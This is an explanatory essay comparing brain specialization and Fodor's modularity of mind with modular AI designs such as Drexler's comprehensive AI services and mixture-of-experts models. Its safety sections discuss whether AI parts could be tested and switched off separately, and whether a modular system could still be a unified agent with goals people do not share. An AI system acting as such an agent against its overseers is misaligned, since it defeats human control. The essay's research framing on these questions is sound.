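# Brain specialization and the modularity of mind as an analogy for modular AI

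## Why compare the parts of an AI system with the regions of the brain?

A complex system is modular when its parts do different jobs and each part interacts more within itself than with the others. Engineers apply the idea to software and engines, and biologists apply it to organs and tissues. Neuroscientists apply it to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, where some regions respond far more to faces than to anything else and others are active mainly when a person speaks or moves a hand. Since the 1980s, philosophers have debated a stricter version for the mind that goes back to Jerry Fodor, in which a module is above all a system that cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while it works.

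The idea matters for safety in artificial intelligence (AI). An agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about goals, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns one very capable agent with goals that people do not share. Some researchers hope to avoid building such an agent by building many limited parts that together have the same abilities, and that people could inspect and switch off one by one. The brain is the obvious precedent, but it is an awkward one because it has specialized regions and yet a person makes plans, keeps promises and for most purposes acts as one agent.

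### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019) worked out this hope at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI system far beyond human ability would not have to be a single mind-like agent, as was commonly assumed, and proposed thinking about services instead. A service is a bounded task that an AI system performs for a user. In the full sense, an AI service is also one that developers can build, test, replace and switch off on its own. One of his examples is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. A better translator might need to know a good deal of psychology, history and chemistry, but that knowledge doesn't give the system a stake in what happens after the translation is finished.

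In Drexler's view, general ability comes from the range of services, and especially from the service of developing new ones. When someone needs a task that no existing system performs, some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others design and build a system, and others test it and monitor how it performs in use. Broad services call on narrower ones, much as a firm calls on its departments. Drexler thinks a pool of services that can produce a system for any task already amounts to general intelligence, and he sees no need for a single agent in it.

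Part of Drexler's case is mathematical. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, they maximize the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The theorem applies to each agent but not to a group of them, so a system composed of such agents need not maximize any utility function or be a single agent, although writers on AI risk had tended to assume it would be one. Drexler wants some of the services to be at odds, with critics competing to find faults in what designers propose. A particular collection of services could still be an agent, and he lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior as a matter for further study.

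He also saw an obstacle in how developers train neural networks. They often train end to end, adjusting the whole network at once to improve its final output, and the parts of such a network do not correspond to tasks that a user would recognize. Drexler wrote that if this method scaled to very broad systems, it might be impossible to identify, separate or individually test their component abilities. He expected it to scale poorly. Networks then had trouble transferring skills even between similar games, and he thought developers would do better by combining focused components.

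In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that his 2019 report had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He said this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that one general system would be more complicated to build, and that general agents now looked easier to develop than he had thought. He kept the rest of his comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model. Developers still adapt general systems to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so general ability can make focused roles easier to fill. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the 2019 report more harshly than Drexler did, for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

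If one network now provides many services, anyone who wants to govern them separately has to find the boundaries between them inside the network. The natural place to look is a mixture of experts, a neural network in which a learned router sends each piece of input to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model in which eight of 128 experts process each token (a word or part of one). If chemistry knowledge turned out to sit in some experts and legal knowledge in others, a developer could run, restrict or delete one set as though it were a separate service.

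Mixture-of-experts models were designed mainly for computing efficiency, not to resemble the brain. Many small networks are easier to train and run than a single big one, as Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* explains. Researchers also disagree about how the experts divide the work. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes them as fine-grained task experts, while Wang and colleagues found that experts in ordinary mixtures specialize in things like prepositions and punctuation. Still, the design resembles the brain, as Drexler noted in 2019. A managing component activates the relevant few experts from a large pool, much as brain scans show different tissue becoming active for different tasks.

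### Two arguments from the brain

People draw opposite lessons from this resemblance, and the hopeful one starts from the brain's efficiency. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, while a 20-watt brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours in its first eighteen years. Salatiello holds that modularity is central to how efficiently people learn and how well they generalize. Salatiello also argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no one set of built-in assumptions suits every problem, and infers that developers should build modules for particular problems instead of a single all-purpose system.

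The theorem is thin support. It averages over all possible problems, including endless ones that the world never poses, and it implies little about how many kinds of machinery the real ones require. The case rests mostly on the brain. It is also a case about efficiency, and to get from there to safety one has to add Drexler's point that people can test and control separate components more easily than a black box. Put together, the two give this argument:

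1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. It owes much of that intelligence to its organization into specialized parts.
3. Parts that are specialized in the way the brain's are can also be separate: someone could remove, restrict or replace one and leave the rest much as it was.
4. Capable AI systems can have the same organization.
5. Therefore developers can build generally intelligent AI from parts that they test, restrict and switch off one at a time, as they would with independent services.

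Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is a question for neuroscience. It depends on how specialized the cortex is and how much of the work is done by regions that take part in nearly every difficult task. The fourth is a question about artificial networks. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, the inference that specialized parts are also separate, which researchers can test by studying brain damage and by deliberately interfering with networks.

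The sceptical lesson comes from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had talked the services model over with Drexler for some months. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, points out that the model depends on each service performing a specific, known task. If any useful piece of computation were enough, each lobe of the brain would count as a "service", and the combination of lobes would be unsafe in all the standard ways. He adds that people are the only example of general intelligence so far, and that people are agents who pursue open-ended goals. Step by step:

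1. The human brain consists of specialized parts.
2. The person whose brain it is acts as a unified agent, which is to say that the parts jointly serve one reasonably consistent set of goals in choosing actions.
3. Whatever makes one agent out of the brain's parts could do the same for the parts of an AI system.
4. Therefore an AI system can consist of specialized parts and still be a unified agent, and dividing it into modules does not by itself remove the agency.

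This argument requires proving less, because a single counterexample refutes the general claim that a modular system cannot be an agent, and a person seems to be such a counterexample. The open questions are how consistent a person's goals are and, above all, what unifies the parts. If unifying them takes a special mechanism, designers might leave it out. But if it only takes parts that share information to get things done, then leaving out that sharing would mean giving up most of what makes the parts useful together.

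Drexler responds to the appeal to human beings by pointing out that evolution had to produce whole organisms, each of which learns from its own experience and must stay alive to reproduce. An AI system can instead be a downloaded file, trained on data from many sources, that runs for one task and stops. Ngo thinks AI progress resembles evolution in that it owes more to semi-random search with a lot of computing power than to principled design. He also expects efficiency to favor combining services, since people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks and AI services may well end up needing similar ones. The human case is therefore a decent guide to what is possible, but whether it predicts what developers will build is disputed.

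The two conclusions do not contradict each other. Ngo says he is not arguing against general AI being modular. He objects to requiring that people specify the modules, or even understand them. A system could have removable parts and still be an agent, and removing its knowledge of chemistry would then make it a less dangerous agent. Both uses of the brain analogy could also fail at once. If the brain's parts are specialized but too entangled to separate, the hopeful argument loses its third premise, and the sceptic's example tells us little about services that really do run separately.

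### Four meanings of "modular"

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "modular" for four properties. A part is *specialized* when it contributes much more to one kind of task than to others. It is *encapsulated* when it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the system while processing its input. It is *separable* to the degree that someone can remove, test or restrict it, or run it alone, without changing the rest. It has *goals of its own* when it chooses actions to achieve ends that need not be those of the whole system.

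A part of a restaurant kitchen can be specialized, be encapsulated, be separable or have goals without having the other three properties. The pizza oven is specialized because it bakes hardly anything but pizza. It adjusts its heat to incoming orders, so it is not encapsulated, and it forms part of the chimney wall, so nobody can remove it without disturbing the rest. The main circuit breaker is encapsulated because it trips on the current alone, whatever the cooks know. But it serves every dish equally, and the kitchen can't run without it. The tablet on the counter is separable because the cooks can finish the evening with pen and paper if it breaks. They use it for recipes, stock lists and timers, and it reads the restaurant's shared files. These three objects have no goals, but the head cook does, including leaving to open a rival restaurant. She does a bit of everything, she knows whatever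 anyone in the building knows, and the kitchen could not open without her.

The hopeful argument infers separability from specialization, but the pizza oven example shows that one doesn't automatically follow from the other. This inference is easy to make without noticing, because the word "modular" can already imply both. Salatiello describes the modules of a typical modular system as specialized, sparsely interacting and largely autonomous, so a reader who agrees that the brain is modular in this sense has granted most of the separability before seeing any evidence for it. Drexler's services need separability and a bounded task, but much less encapsulation, given how much his translator may know. Parts without goals can also make up a whole that has them. People have goals, though no one supposes that the patch of cortex that handles faces does.

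### How researchers look for specialized parts

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, which rises in an area a few seconds after its nerve cells become more active. Researchers compare the signal while a person does two different tasks and map where it differs. The method covers the whole brain and needs no surgery. But each point on the map combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells or more, and a region can be active during a task without being needed for it.

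Brain damage comes closer to showing what a task depends on. If a stroke leaves a patient unable to recognize faces but still able to recognize objects, the damaged region may specialize in faces, or faces may be harder to recognize, so that damage almost anywhere would impair that task first. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who can recognize faces but not objects makes the second explanation much less likely. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse. It is good evidence of specialization but weaker evidence of separability, because strokes do not follow the borders between regions and the brain keeps adjusting afterwards.

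Researchers can deliberately damage an artificial network through ablation, which means disabling chosen units, or chosen directions (patterns of activity across many units), and then checking which abilities suffer. They often do this by setting the units or directions to zero or to their average value. They can undo the damage exactly and repeat the test on every part in turn, which no neurologist can do with a brain. However, the remaining parts may not have been trained to work with a part missing, so a score can drop because they receive abnormal input, even if the missing part did not hold the ability. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in which they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each exam subject, and the scores of an ordinary mixture of experts fell by about ten percentage points.

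## What did Fodor mean by a module?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor meant more by "module" than a specialized part. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he set out to sharpen faculty psychology, the old view that explaining mental life takes many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. Faculty psychologists had divided the mind in two ways. A horizontal faculty, such as memory or attention, works on any subject matter, while a vertical faculty works on only one, such as faces or sentences. Fodor's modules are vertical faculties.

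Fodor declined to give a strict definition. He wrote that modularity comes in degrees, and that by "modular" he always meant modular "to some interesting extent". He described nine features that modular systems tend to share. A system counts as a module if it has most of them to an appreciable degree, though some features count for more than others.

### The nine features

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised July 2025) groups the features by theme. Two features concern the flow of information. *Informational encapsulation* limits what information flows into a module. A module for understanding English could use the sounds that reach the ear and its own stored grammar, but nothing the listener knows about the speaker. *Limited central accessibility* restricts what information flows out of a module. Understanding a sentence probably takes many intermediate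 steps, and the listener is conscious only of the meaning at the end.

Modules are also automatic, quick and superficial. *Mandatory operation* means that the right stimulus starts the module, which then runs to completion whether or not the person wants it to. English speakers, for example, cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. For Fodor, *fast processing* takes half a second or less. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it lag behind the speaker by about 250 milliseconds, or roughly one syllable. *Shallow outputs* is the vaguest item on the list. It seems to mean that the outputs take little computation and are not very specific, so a module for recognizing objects might output the concept of a dog or a chair but not of a proton.

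Two more features concern the brain. *Characteristic breakdown patterns* means that damage can impair the system while leaving others largely intact. For example, people can lose the ability to recognize faces, or to see color or motion, and remain otherwise cognitively normal. *Fixed neural architecture* means that the system runs on particular circuits. In the strongest version, those circuits do nothing else, a claim that researchers who study neural reuse dispute.

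*Domain specificity* means that the system handles a narrow range of inputs. Fodor's domains are mostly narrower than the senses. His examples are color perception, the analysis of visual shape, sentence parsing, and face and voice recognition. The last feature is *characteristic development*, which Fodor understood as innateness. Experience triggers the system's growth but teaches it little, and the growth follows a regular schedule. For example, children in all cultures tend to produce single words at about 12 months, telegram-like sentences at 18 months and complex grammar at 24 months.

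### Why encapsulation carries the most weight

Psychologists often illustrate encapsulation with the Müller-Lyer illusion, which uses two horizontal lines of equal length with arrowheads at their ends. The arrowheads point inwards on one line and outwards on the other, and the line with inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer. It still looks longer to a viewer who has measured both lines and is convinced that they are equal.

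The viewer now knows the correct length but still sees the wrong one. If vision could use everything the viewer knew, the measurement should correct the appearance. Fodor's explanation is that the visual system uses only the light that reaches the eye and its own built-in assumptions, so it cannot use the viewer's new belief.

Encapsulation also helps explain other features on the list. A system that consults little information can work fast. A system that cannot take a person's wishes into account will run whether or not the person wants it to. And a system with little information to use can reach only shallow conclusions that take little computation. This is why Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential, whereas a module might lack one of the other features.

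The psychologist Max Coltheart thought Fodor should have defined a module simply as a domain-specific system, and several evolutionary psychologists deny that modules have to be encapsulated at all. Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, argues that nobody can settle such disputes by choosing features for a definition, because a theory of modules should explain those features. His example comes from the psychologist Ken Cheng. Rats use many kinds of cue, but Cheng found that a lost rat uses only geometric cues to work out where it is, even when the geometry fits two places and other cues would tell them apart. Cheng proposed that the rat relies on a module that takes in only geometric information. If "module" just means "encapsulated system", Cheng has only renamed the rat's limitation, not explained it. Butterfill thinks something underlying the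 features must make them occur together, and he looks for it in the kind of computation that modules carry out. Fodor wouldn't have objected to this search, because he took modules to be a natural kind, a real class of things whose members have many properties in common, and he used his list of features to point towards it.

Encapsulation is a stronger property than *cognitive impenetrability*, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. A system is cognitively impenetrable if a person's beliefs and desires cannot directly influence how it works. An encapsulated system shuts out all outside information, including information from other perceptual systems. A system can therefore be impenetrable without being encapsulated. For example, a person's beliefs and desires might have no direct influence on hearing, which could still use visual information. The Müller-Lyer illusion is direct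 evidence only for impenetrability, because it shows that a belief fails to influence the visual system.

### Are perception and language really encapsulated?

Fodor argued that the mind's input systems are modular but its central systems are not. Input systems take raw signals from the eyes, ears and other senses and infer what is out there, and Fodor counted language among these systems. Central systems use the results to form beliefs and decide what to do.

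The philosopher Jesse Prinz challenged the positive half of Fodor's thesis with evidence that information crosses the boundaries Fodor drew. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" hear "da", so vision changes what they hear. Defenders reply that hearing speech involves lip movements as well as sound. If one speech module takes in both as input, it may still be closed to everything else.

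That reply is reasonable for speech, where sounds and lip movements belong to the same event, but it works less well for the double flash illusion. Viewers shown one flash accompanied by two beeps report seeing two flashes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no plausible single module whose subject matter includes both the flash and the beeps. Defenders can retreat to the weaker claim that vision is impenetrable, since the illusion gives no reason to think that what people know can change what they see. But this gives up encapsulation in Fodor's sense, at least for the part of vision that the beeps affect.

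Phoneme restoration is a more direct challenge, because it seems to involve knowledge. Experimenters cut the first "s" out of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence about state governors and put a cough in its place. Listeners fill in the missing sound. A defender could explain this by giving the language module its own dictionary, since "legislatures" is the English word that fits the gap. But a dictionary alone can't explain how listeners fill gaps that several words would fit. If they hear a cough followed by "eel is on the axle", they supply the "wh" of "wheel". If the sentence ends in "orange" instead, they supply the "p" of "peel". In both cases, the word that determines what they hear comes after the gap.

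A defender could also put the association between wheels and axles in the module's dictionary. That might be right, since a store of vocabulary could easily link words that often occur together. But each time a defender moves more general knowledge into the module to accommodate a result, encapsulation rules out less. The evidence from language is harder for Fodor to explain than the evidence from vision.

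Even susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with culture and age. In a 1966 study, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits found that adults in Western cultures were more susceptible than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert were nearly immune. Children before adolescence were generally more susceptible than adults of the same culture. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich concluded that long experience can shape how the visual system works, which weakens the idea that vision develops according to a fixed inner program.

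These findings are much less of a problem for encapsulation. McCauley and Henrich themselves say that none of them shows a belief changing how the lines look at the time. Defenders compare vision with language. Children in different places acquire different languages, but on Fodor's view they do so with the same kind of module, set differently by the environment during development. Someone whose visual system was set in this way may be no more able than any other viewer to change how the lines look by measuring them with a ruler.

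Other experimenters have tested whether beliefs and desires can change perception immediately. People report that desirable objects look closer, and that a gray picture of an object has some of the object's usual color. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who defend impenetrability, object that such reports may reflect judgment or attention. The heavy-ball effect supports their objection, because it disappeared when other experimenters told participants to go only by how far away the target looked. The throwers had probably judged the target to be farther away because it was harder to hit.

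Another objection comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and passes only the errors upwards. The philosopher Andy Clark infers that perceiving largely means using what one already knows, so the boundary between perception and thought may disappear. Zoe Drayson replies that even if each level of such a system influences the one just below, the influence need not travel all the way down, so a belief at the top could leave early vision unaffected.

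On balance, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Fodor's. Beliefs have little effect on much of what people see, but the perceptual systems share more information with one another than he thought.

### Why Fodor thought reasoning could not be modular

Fodor based the negative half of his thesis on what forming a belief requires. Evidence is rarely conclusive, so a person has to judge whether it is good enough, and Fodor thought this judgment has two properties that an encapsulated system could not have.

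One is *isotropy*, meaning that anything a person knows could bear on whether something else is true. Butterfill gives the example of Sarah, who misses a conference. Her absence may be good evidence that she is ill, until someone learns that she couldn't resist visiting a cheese factory. Nobody could have specified in advance that cheese factories are relevant to questions about health. Fodor took his model from science, where in principle a finding in botany could constrain a theory in astronomy if somebody saw the connection.

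The other is the *Quinean* property, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well supported a belief is depends partly on qualities of the whole body of beliefs, such as how simple it is and how little of it the person would have to revise. Suppose someone explains Sarah's absence by saying she has been a spy for ten years. This accounts for her empty chair as well as illness does, and no single stored fact rules it out. But it is less well supported, because to accept it her colleagues would have to revise what they believe about her job, her friends and her travels, while illness leaves those beliefs in place.

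A system with either property needs access to everything the person believes, and an encapsulated system lacks that access. Central systems therefore cannot be encapsulated. Since encapsulation is the most important mark of a module, they are not modules in Fodor's sense.

Fodor's argument compares everyday reasoning with science, although scientists have journals, colleagues and decades in which to notice that botany bears on astronomy, while someone wondering about Sarah has a minute. The argument requires only that the relevant fact could come from almost anywhere, not that people consult everything they know or do it well. This premise is hard to deny, and philosophers who think that reasoning is modular too have mostly weakened the requirement of encapsulation rather than dispute it.

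Fodor found his own conclusion depressing. He proposed a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", which says that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. One reason he gave was that if every central process has access to all the information, there is little reason to expect special wiring for each, so researchers would find little by looking for where particular kinds of thinking happen in the brain. He wrote this before functional MRI existed, so others could later check the prediction. His other reason was that scientists make progress by finding simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place, which modules do and central systems do not.

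Fodor's pessimism persuaded fewer people than his argument. Steven Pinker objects that Fodor's case against computational models of thought applies to only one of several notions of computation that cognitive scientists use. In *Too little and too latent*, a commentary on the book, Morton (1985) disagreed with Fodor about what central processes are like and whether anyone could study them. He joked that he couldn't credit his belief system with the integrity that Fodor saw in his own. People do hold beliefs that they never bring together, and psychologists can investigate how far a mind falls short of Fodor's ideal.

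### Where the agent is in Fodor's picture

In Fodor's account, modules supply conclusions about what is there and what someone has said. The central system makes the decisions by weighing these conclusions against everything else the person believes and wants, then passes its results to the systems that move the body. For example, after a person has measured the Müller-Lyer lines, vision still presents one as longer, but if asked which line's length to use for a shelf, the person says that it makes no difference.

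So a person can lose a module and remain the same agent with less information. Someone who can no longer recognize faces may still want to meet a friend for lunch, and can find them by a familiar coat or voice. Fodor also held that good science needs parts that behave in isolation much as they do in place, which is close to what separability requires. If he was right, the human mind has clear boundaries around the systems that inform decisions but none within the system that makes them. The brain would then support the case for modular AI only for the parts that matter least to agency.

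Encapsulation also has a drawback that bears on whether designers could do without such a center. Modules limited to information from their own domains would never connect the cheese factory with Sarah's health, however good each one was, unless something else had access to all their outputs. That is a reason to think general intelligence needs a place where information comes together, but not that this place must have goals, or consistent ones. Fodor's argument is about belief, and a system that can draw on everything a person knows might still serve conflicting desires.

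## Is reasoning itself made of modules?

Fodor considered the senses and language modular, but treated belief, planning and decision making as the work of one open system. Several theorists instead hold that the whole mind, including reasoning and decision making, consists largely of modules, a thesis that philosophers call massive modularity. Its best-known defenders are the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Carruthers. If they are right, even the part of the mind that makes decisions has parts of its own, and the brain seems a better precedent for modular AI than Fodor's account suggests. How much better depends on their definition of a module, which is much less strict than Fodor's.

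### A looser kind of module

Cosmides and Tooby think the mind contains a great many mechanisms, each evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. Their list includes modules for recognizing faces, using tools, reading emotions and caring for children, and they compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife. Each module has concepts and procedures suited to its subject, so Cosmides and Tooby keep Fodor's domain specificity. Whether they keep encapsulation is disputed. Their critics Woodward and Cowie read evolutionary psychologists as committed to it, while other evolutionary psychologists say the field never was.

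Sperber distinguishes a module's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to process, from its actual domain, which is whatever meets its input conditions. The proper domain of a face module is other people's faces, but its actual domain might also include masks and cartoons. A module can therefore process things that our ancestors never saw.

Pinker defines a module by the operations it performs on information. His example of a specialized system that isn't isolated is an internet search engine, which does one job but can reach the whole internet. In comments published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, in *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), he called "module" a misleading metaphor for specialization and said that, as far as he knew, Fodor had coined "massive modularity" as a term of abuse. Sperber accepted the label, and his *Modularity and relevance*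 (2005) set out to explain how a massively modular mind could be flexible and sensitive to context.

Carruthers is the most explicit about which features of Fodor's modules massive modularity must give up. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), he wrote that massive modularity would not be even remotely plausible if "module" meant Fodor's kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped encapsulation, speed, shallow outputs and innateness, and later also domain specificity, automatic operation and circuits that serve only one module. The two remaining features are that damage can impair a module while sparing others, and that the rest of the mind has no access to a module's inner workings.

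Carruthers also proposed a weaker sort of encapsulation. A Fodorian module can use no outside information while it works, whereas one of Carruthers's modules can use some but never all of it. Fodor would call such a module unencapsulated, so his argument about Sarah and the cheese factory doesn't refute modules of this kind. Their existence doesn't refute him either, since he never denied that reasoning might have specialized parts.

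### Why expect modules in reasoning?

Carruthers argues from how evolution builds complicated things:

1. Evolution assembles complex biological systems bit by bit.
2. It can do this only if the systems consist of largely autonomous components, each of which natural selection can modify separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. Therefore the human mind probably consists of such components.

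The second premise rests on the idea that if every improvement in recognizing faces made people worse at judging distances, selection would struggle to improve either. Woodward and Cowie object that many traits do not vary separately. Selection could not easily change the number of lungs without changing other traits, because the processes that produce two lungs depend on those that make the body symmetrical. Constraints on how nerve cells form also seem to prevent selection from enlarging one brain area without changing the others.

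Even if the second premise were true, it would be about change over many generations. Selection could alter the heart without changing the ears, but the ears would stop working if the heart were removed. So the argument supports separability less than the phrase "autonomous components" suggests.

Cosmides and Tooby argue from the problems themselves:

1. The human mind is a product of natural selection.
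2. To survive and reproduce, human ancestors had to solve recurring problems such as finding food, shelter and mates.
3. Modular systems solve such problems more quickly, efficiently and reliably than other systems do, so selection would have favored them.
4. Therefore the human mind is probably massively modular.

The third premise is the contested one. It has some appeal, because a good rule for choosing fruit is little help in choosing an ally. But the philosopher Richard Samuels points out that a few general-purpose processors could draw on a library of specialized information, much as one cook with a shelf of cookbooks can make both Thai and French food. The need for specialized solutions is therefore an argument for specialized knowledge, which might not need its own specialized processors.

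Carruthers himself warns against imagining the mind as a set of elegantly engineered devices. Evolution builds on what already exists, so new abilities often come from linking and adapting old systems. In *Moderately massive modularity*, he cites a proposal that people's ability to work out what others think combines purpose-built components, components borrowed from other systems, and some general-purpose functions. He still counts the core of that ability as a module.

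Carruthers also argues from animals to humans. In the reconstruction given by Wilson (2008) in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, animal minds are massively modular and human minds extend them step by step, so human minds are probably massively modular too. Wilson replies that a long series of small extensions could remove a feature that each single step nearly preserved.

The last general argument is about computation:

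1. Mental processes are computations.
2. The computations must be tractable, which means that a brain can finish them with the time and energy it has.
3. A process is tractable only if the system that runs it lacks access to some of the information stored elsewhere.
4. Therefore the mind consists entirely of systems with restricted access.
5. Therefore the mind is probably massively modular.

This argument starts from a real problem. A hundred beliefs have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, too many for any brain to check before making an everyday decision. But Samuels objects that the third premise confuses having access to information with using all of it. Someone with a library card has access to a million books but can answer a question by opening three. A defender can reply that choosing the right three is the hard part. That is true, but a module that can reach only one shelf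 doesn't solve this problem when the answer is on another shelf.

The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson goes further and argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability. It isn't sufficient because even a fully encapsulated chess program, with access only to the rules and the current position, can't search every possible game. Restricted access also doesn't imply modules, because a system could lack some information without being specialized for anything.

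### The cheater-detection module

These arguments are too general to settle what any particular piece of reasoning depends on. The most famous experimental evidence for a module in reasoning comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "If the letter is X, then the number is 5." Suppose the visible sides show X, B, 5 and 7. To test the rule, a participant has to turn over the X and the 7, since only an X paired with a number other than 5 would break it. Many people choose the X and the 5, although nothing on the back of the 5 could break the rule. Typically fewer than a quarter of participants get it right.

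Cosmides found that people do much better when the rule governs a social exchange, in which someone may take a benefit only after giving something up or meeting a requirement. In one of her stories, if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. Tattoos mark married men, and the islanders allow only married men to eat cassava, which they regard as an aphrodisiac. In her 1989 experiments, roughly three quarters of participants picked the correct cards, those for the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. When the story presented a similar rule as a description of local habits, about a quarter or fewer did. Both rules were new to the participants, so familiarity does not explain the gap. Cosmides proposed that people have a mechanism specialized for detecting cheaters.

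A later experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug suggests that the participants weren't just reasoning more logically. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, give its rule as "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension." People in the worker's role tended to look for employees who had earned a pension but not received it, which is also what logic requires. Those in the employer's role tended to look for employees drawing a pension they hadn't earned. Drawing an unearned pension doesn't break the rule as stated, but the employer would certainly regard it as cheating.

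There are several rival explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general schemas for permission, of the form "to do this, you must first do that", and apply them whether or not anybody could cheat. This would explain why people also do well with safety rules, such as a rule that anyone who cleans up spilled blood must wear rubber gloves. Defenders of cheater detection answer that a separate mechanism handles hazards, and they can point to a patient with brain damage who did much worse with exchange rules than with safety rules. However, Jesse Prinz notes that such difficulties come with other social impairments, which suggests damage to something broader than a cheater detector.

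Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that people turn over the cards that seem relevant to them, and that the wording and the story determine which cards those are. By changing what seemed relevant, they got good performance on rules that had nothing to do with cheating. Sperber thus rejects the best-known evidence for the view, which he shares, that reasoning is made of modules. Fodor attributed the effect to the kind of rule. He argued that participants in the two versions are solving different problems, because a claim about letters and numbers can be false, while a requirement can only be disobeyed.

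The results show convincingly that the content of a problem changes how people reason about it, but they are much weaker evidence for a mechanism that deals only with cheating. Still, the proposal made predictions that other researchers could test, which supports the general claim of *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026).

A cheater-detection module would also do less than its name might suggest. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, define it by its inputs and outputs. It takes in events in which someone intentionally tries to get a benefit without paying the cost, and passes them to other systems, which organize the response. So even if the module exists, it doesn't determine whether someone complains, retaliates or forgives a friend.

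### What sends each problem to the right module?

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), a reply to Pinker's *How the Mind Works*, Fodor argued that a mind could not consist entirely of modules. In his example, one module reasons about triangles and another about squares. Some mechanism has to send each shape to the right module, and because it must take in both shapes, its domain is wider than either module's. If that mechanism is itself a module, something else must supply its inputs, and the same problem arises again. Fodor concluded that a mind with specialized modules needs at least one mechanism that is less specialized than they are.

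This input problem is harder for a module that detects cheating than for one that detects shapes. Light from a triangle differs from light from a square, but no pattern of light marks an event as a social exchange. To tell that one person owes another a favor, an observer may need to know their history, their intentions and the local customs. Fodor suspected that recognizing a social exchange takes much of the intelligence that the module was supposed to explain.

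The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered by comparing modules with enzymes. Nothing in a cell directs each molecule to the right enzyme. Many kinds of enzyme float among the same molecules, and each binds only to those that fit its shape. *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (Barrett, 2005) proposed that perceptual systems post their results in a common pool. Each module takes up the representations that match its template and returns its own results in a form that other modules can use. Eyes and ears also work without a router, since light and sound reach both and each responds to only one.

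The enzyme model answers the argument about triangles and squares by showing that specialized systems can pick out their own inputs without a separate sorter. It answers the argument about cheating less completely, because some earlier process still has to turn a scene of people talking and handing things over into a representation that fits the cheater-detection template. In principle, a chain of modules could do this, with one recognizing people, another their goals, and another benefits and costs. But Barrett's analogy alone cannot show that such a chain would handle the variety of real bargains.

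Modules that draw on a common pool might also process the same input and produce conflicting conclusions. Sperber suggests that processing goes to whatever is most salient or relevant at the time. Carruthers calls the result a "virtual executive" because it does an executive's work although no actual executive exists. The drawback is that Barrett's modules are far from isolated. They have wide access to information and are selective only about what they process, so restricting the information available to one module would mean restricting what the others put in the pool.

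### How could modules produce flexible thought?

Explaining how inputs reach modules doesn't explain how a person combines ideas from several domains in one thought. Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny made this point with the example of Max, whose confederate claims to have withdrawn money from their London bank that day. Max might doubt him because of a public holiday, a blackout, or a sighting of him in New York at lunchtime. Currie and Sterelny argued that if nearly anything could bear on whether somebody is lying, a closed module can't make that judgment.

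Carruthers replies that the module for understanding other minds does only part of the reasoning. It can infer that the confederate is lying if he believes he didn't withdraw the money, and that people generally know whether they have done something so recent and memorable. It then needs the answer to an ordinary factual question, whether he withdrew the money. Another system works out that he did not, because the banks were closed, and the module concludes that he is lying. The module therefore needs very little of Max's knowledge about banks.

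Carruthers uses language to explain how ideas from different modules combine in a single thought. The language system can receive results from every module that deals in concepts, because people can talk about any of them. It also understands and produces language. Suppose someone is looking for an object in a room. A geometry module might supply the thought that the object is in the corner with a long wall to the left, and a module for the properties of objects might add that it is near the red wall. Speakers can put one phrase inside another, so the language system can join the two thoughts into one sentence that uses both walls to identify the corner. When the person says the sentence silently, the language system takes it in again and the other modules can work on it. On this view, conscious reasoning consists partly of such cycles of inner speech.

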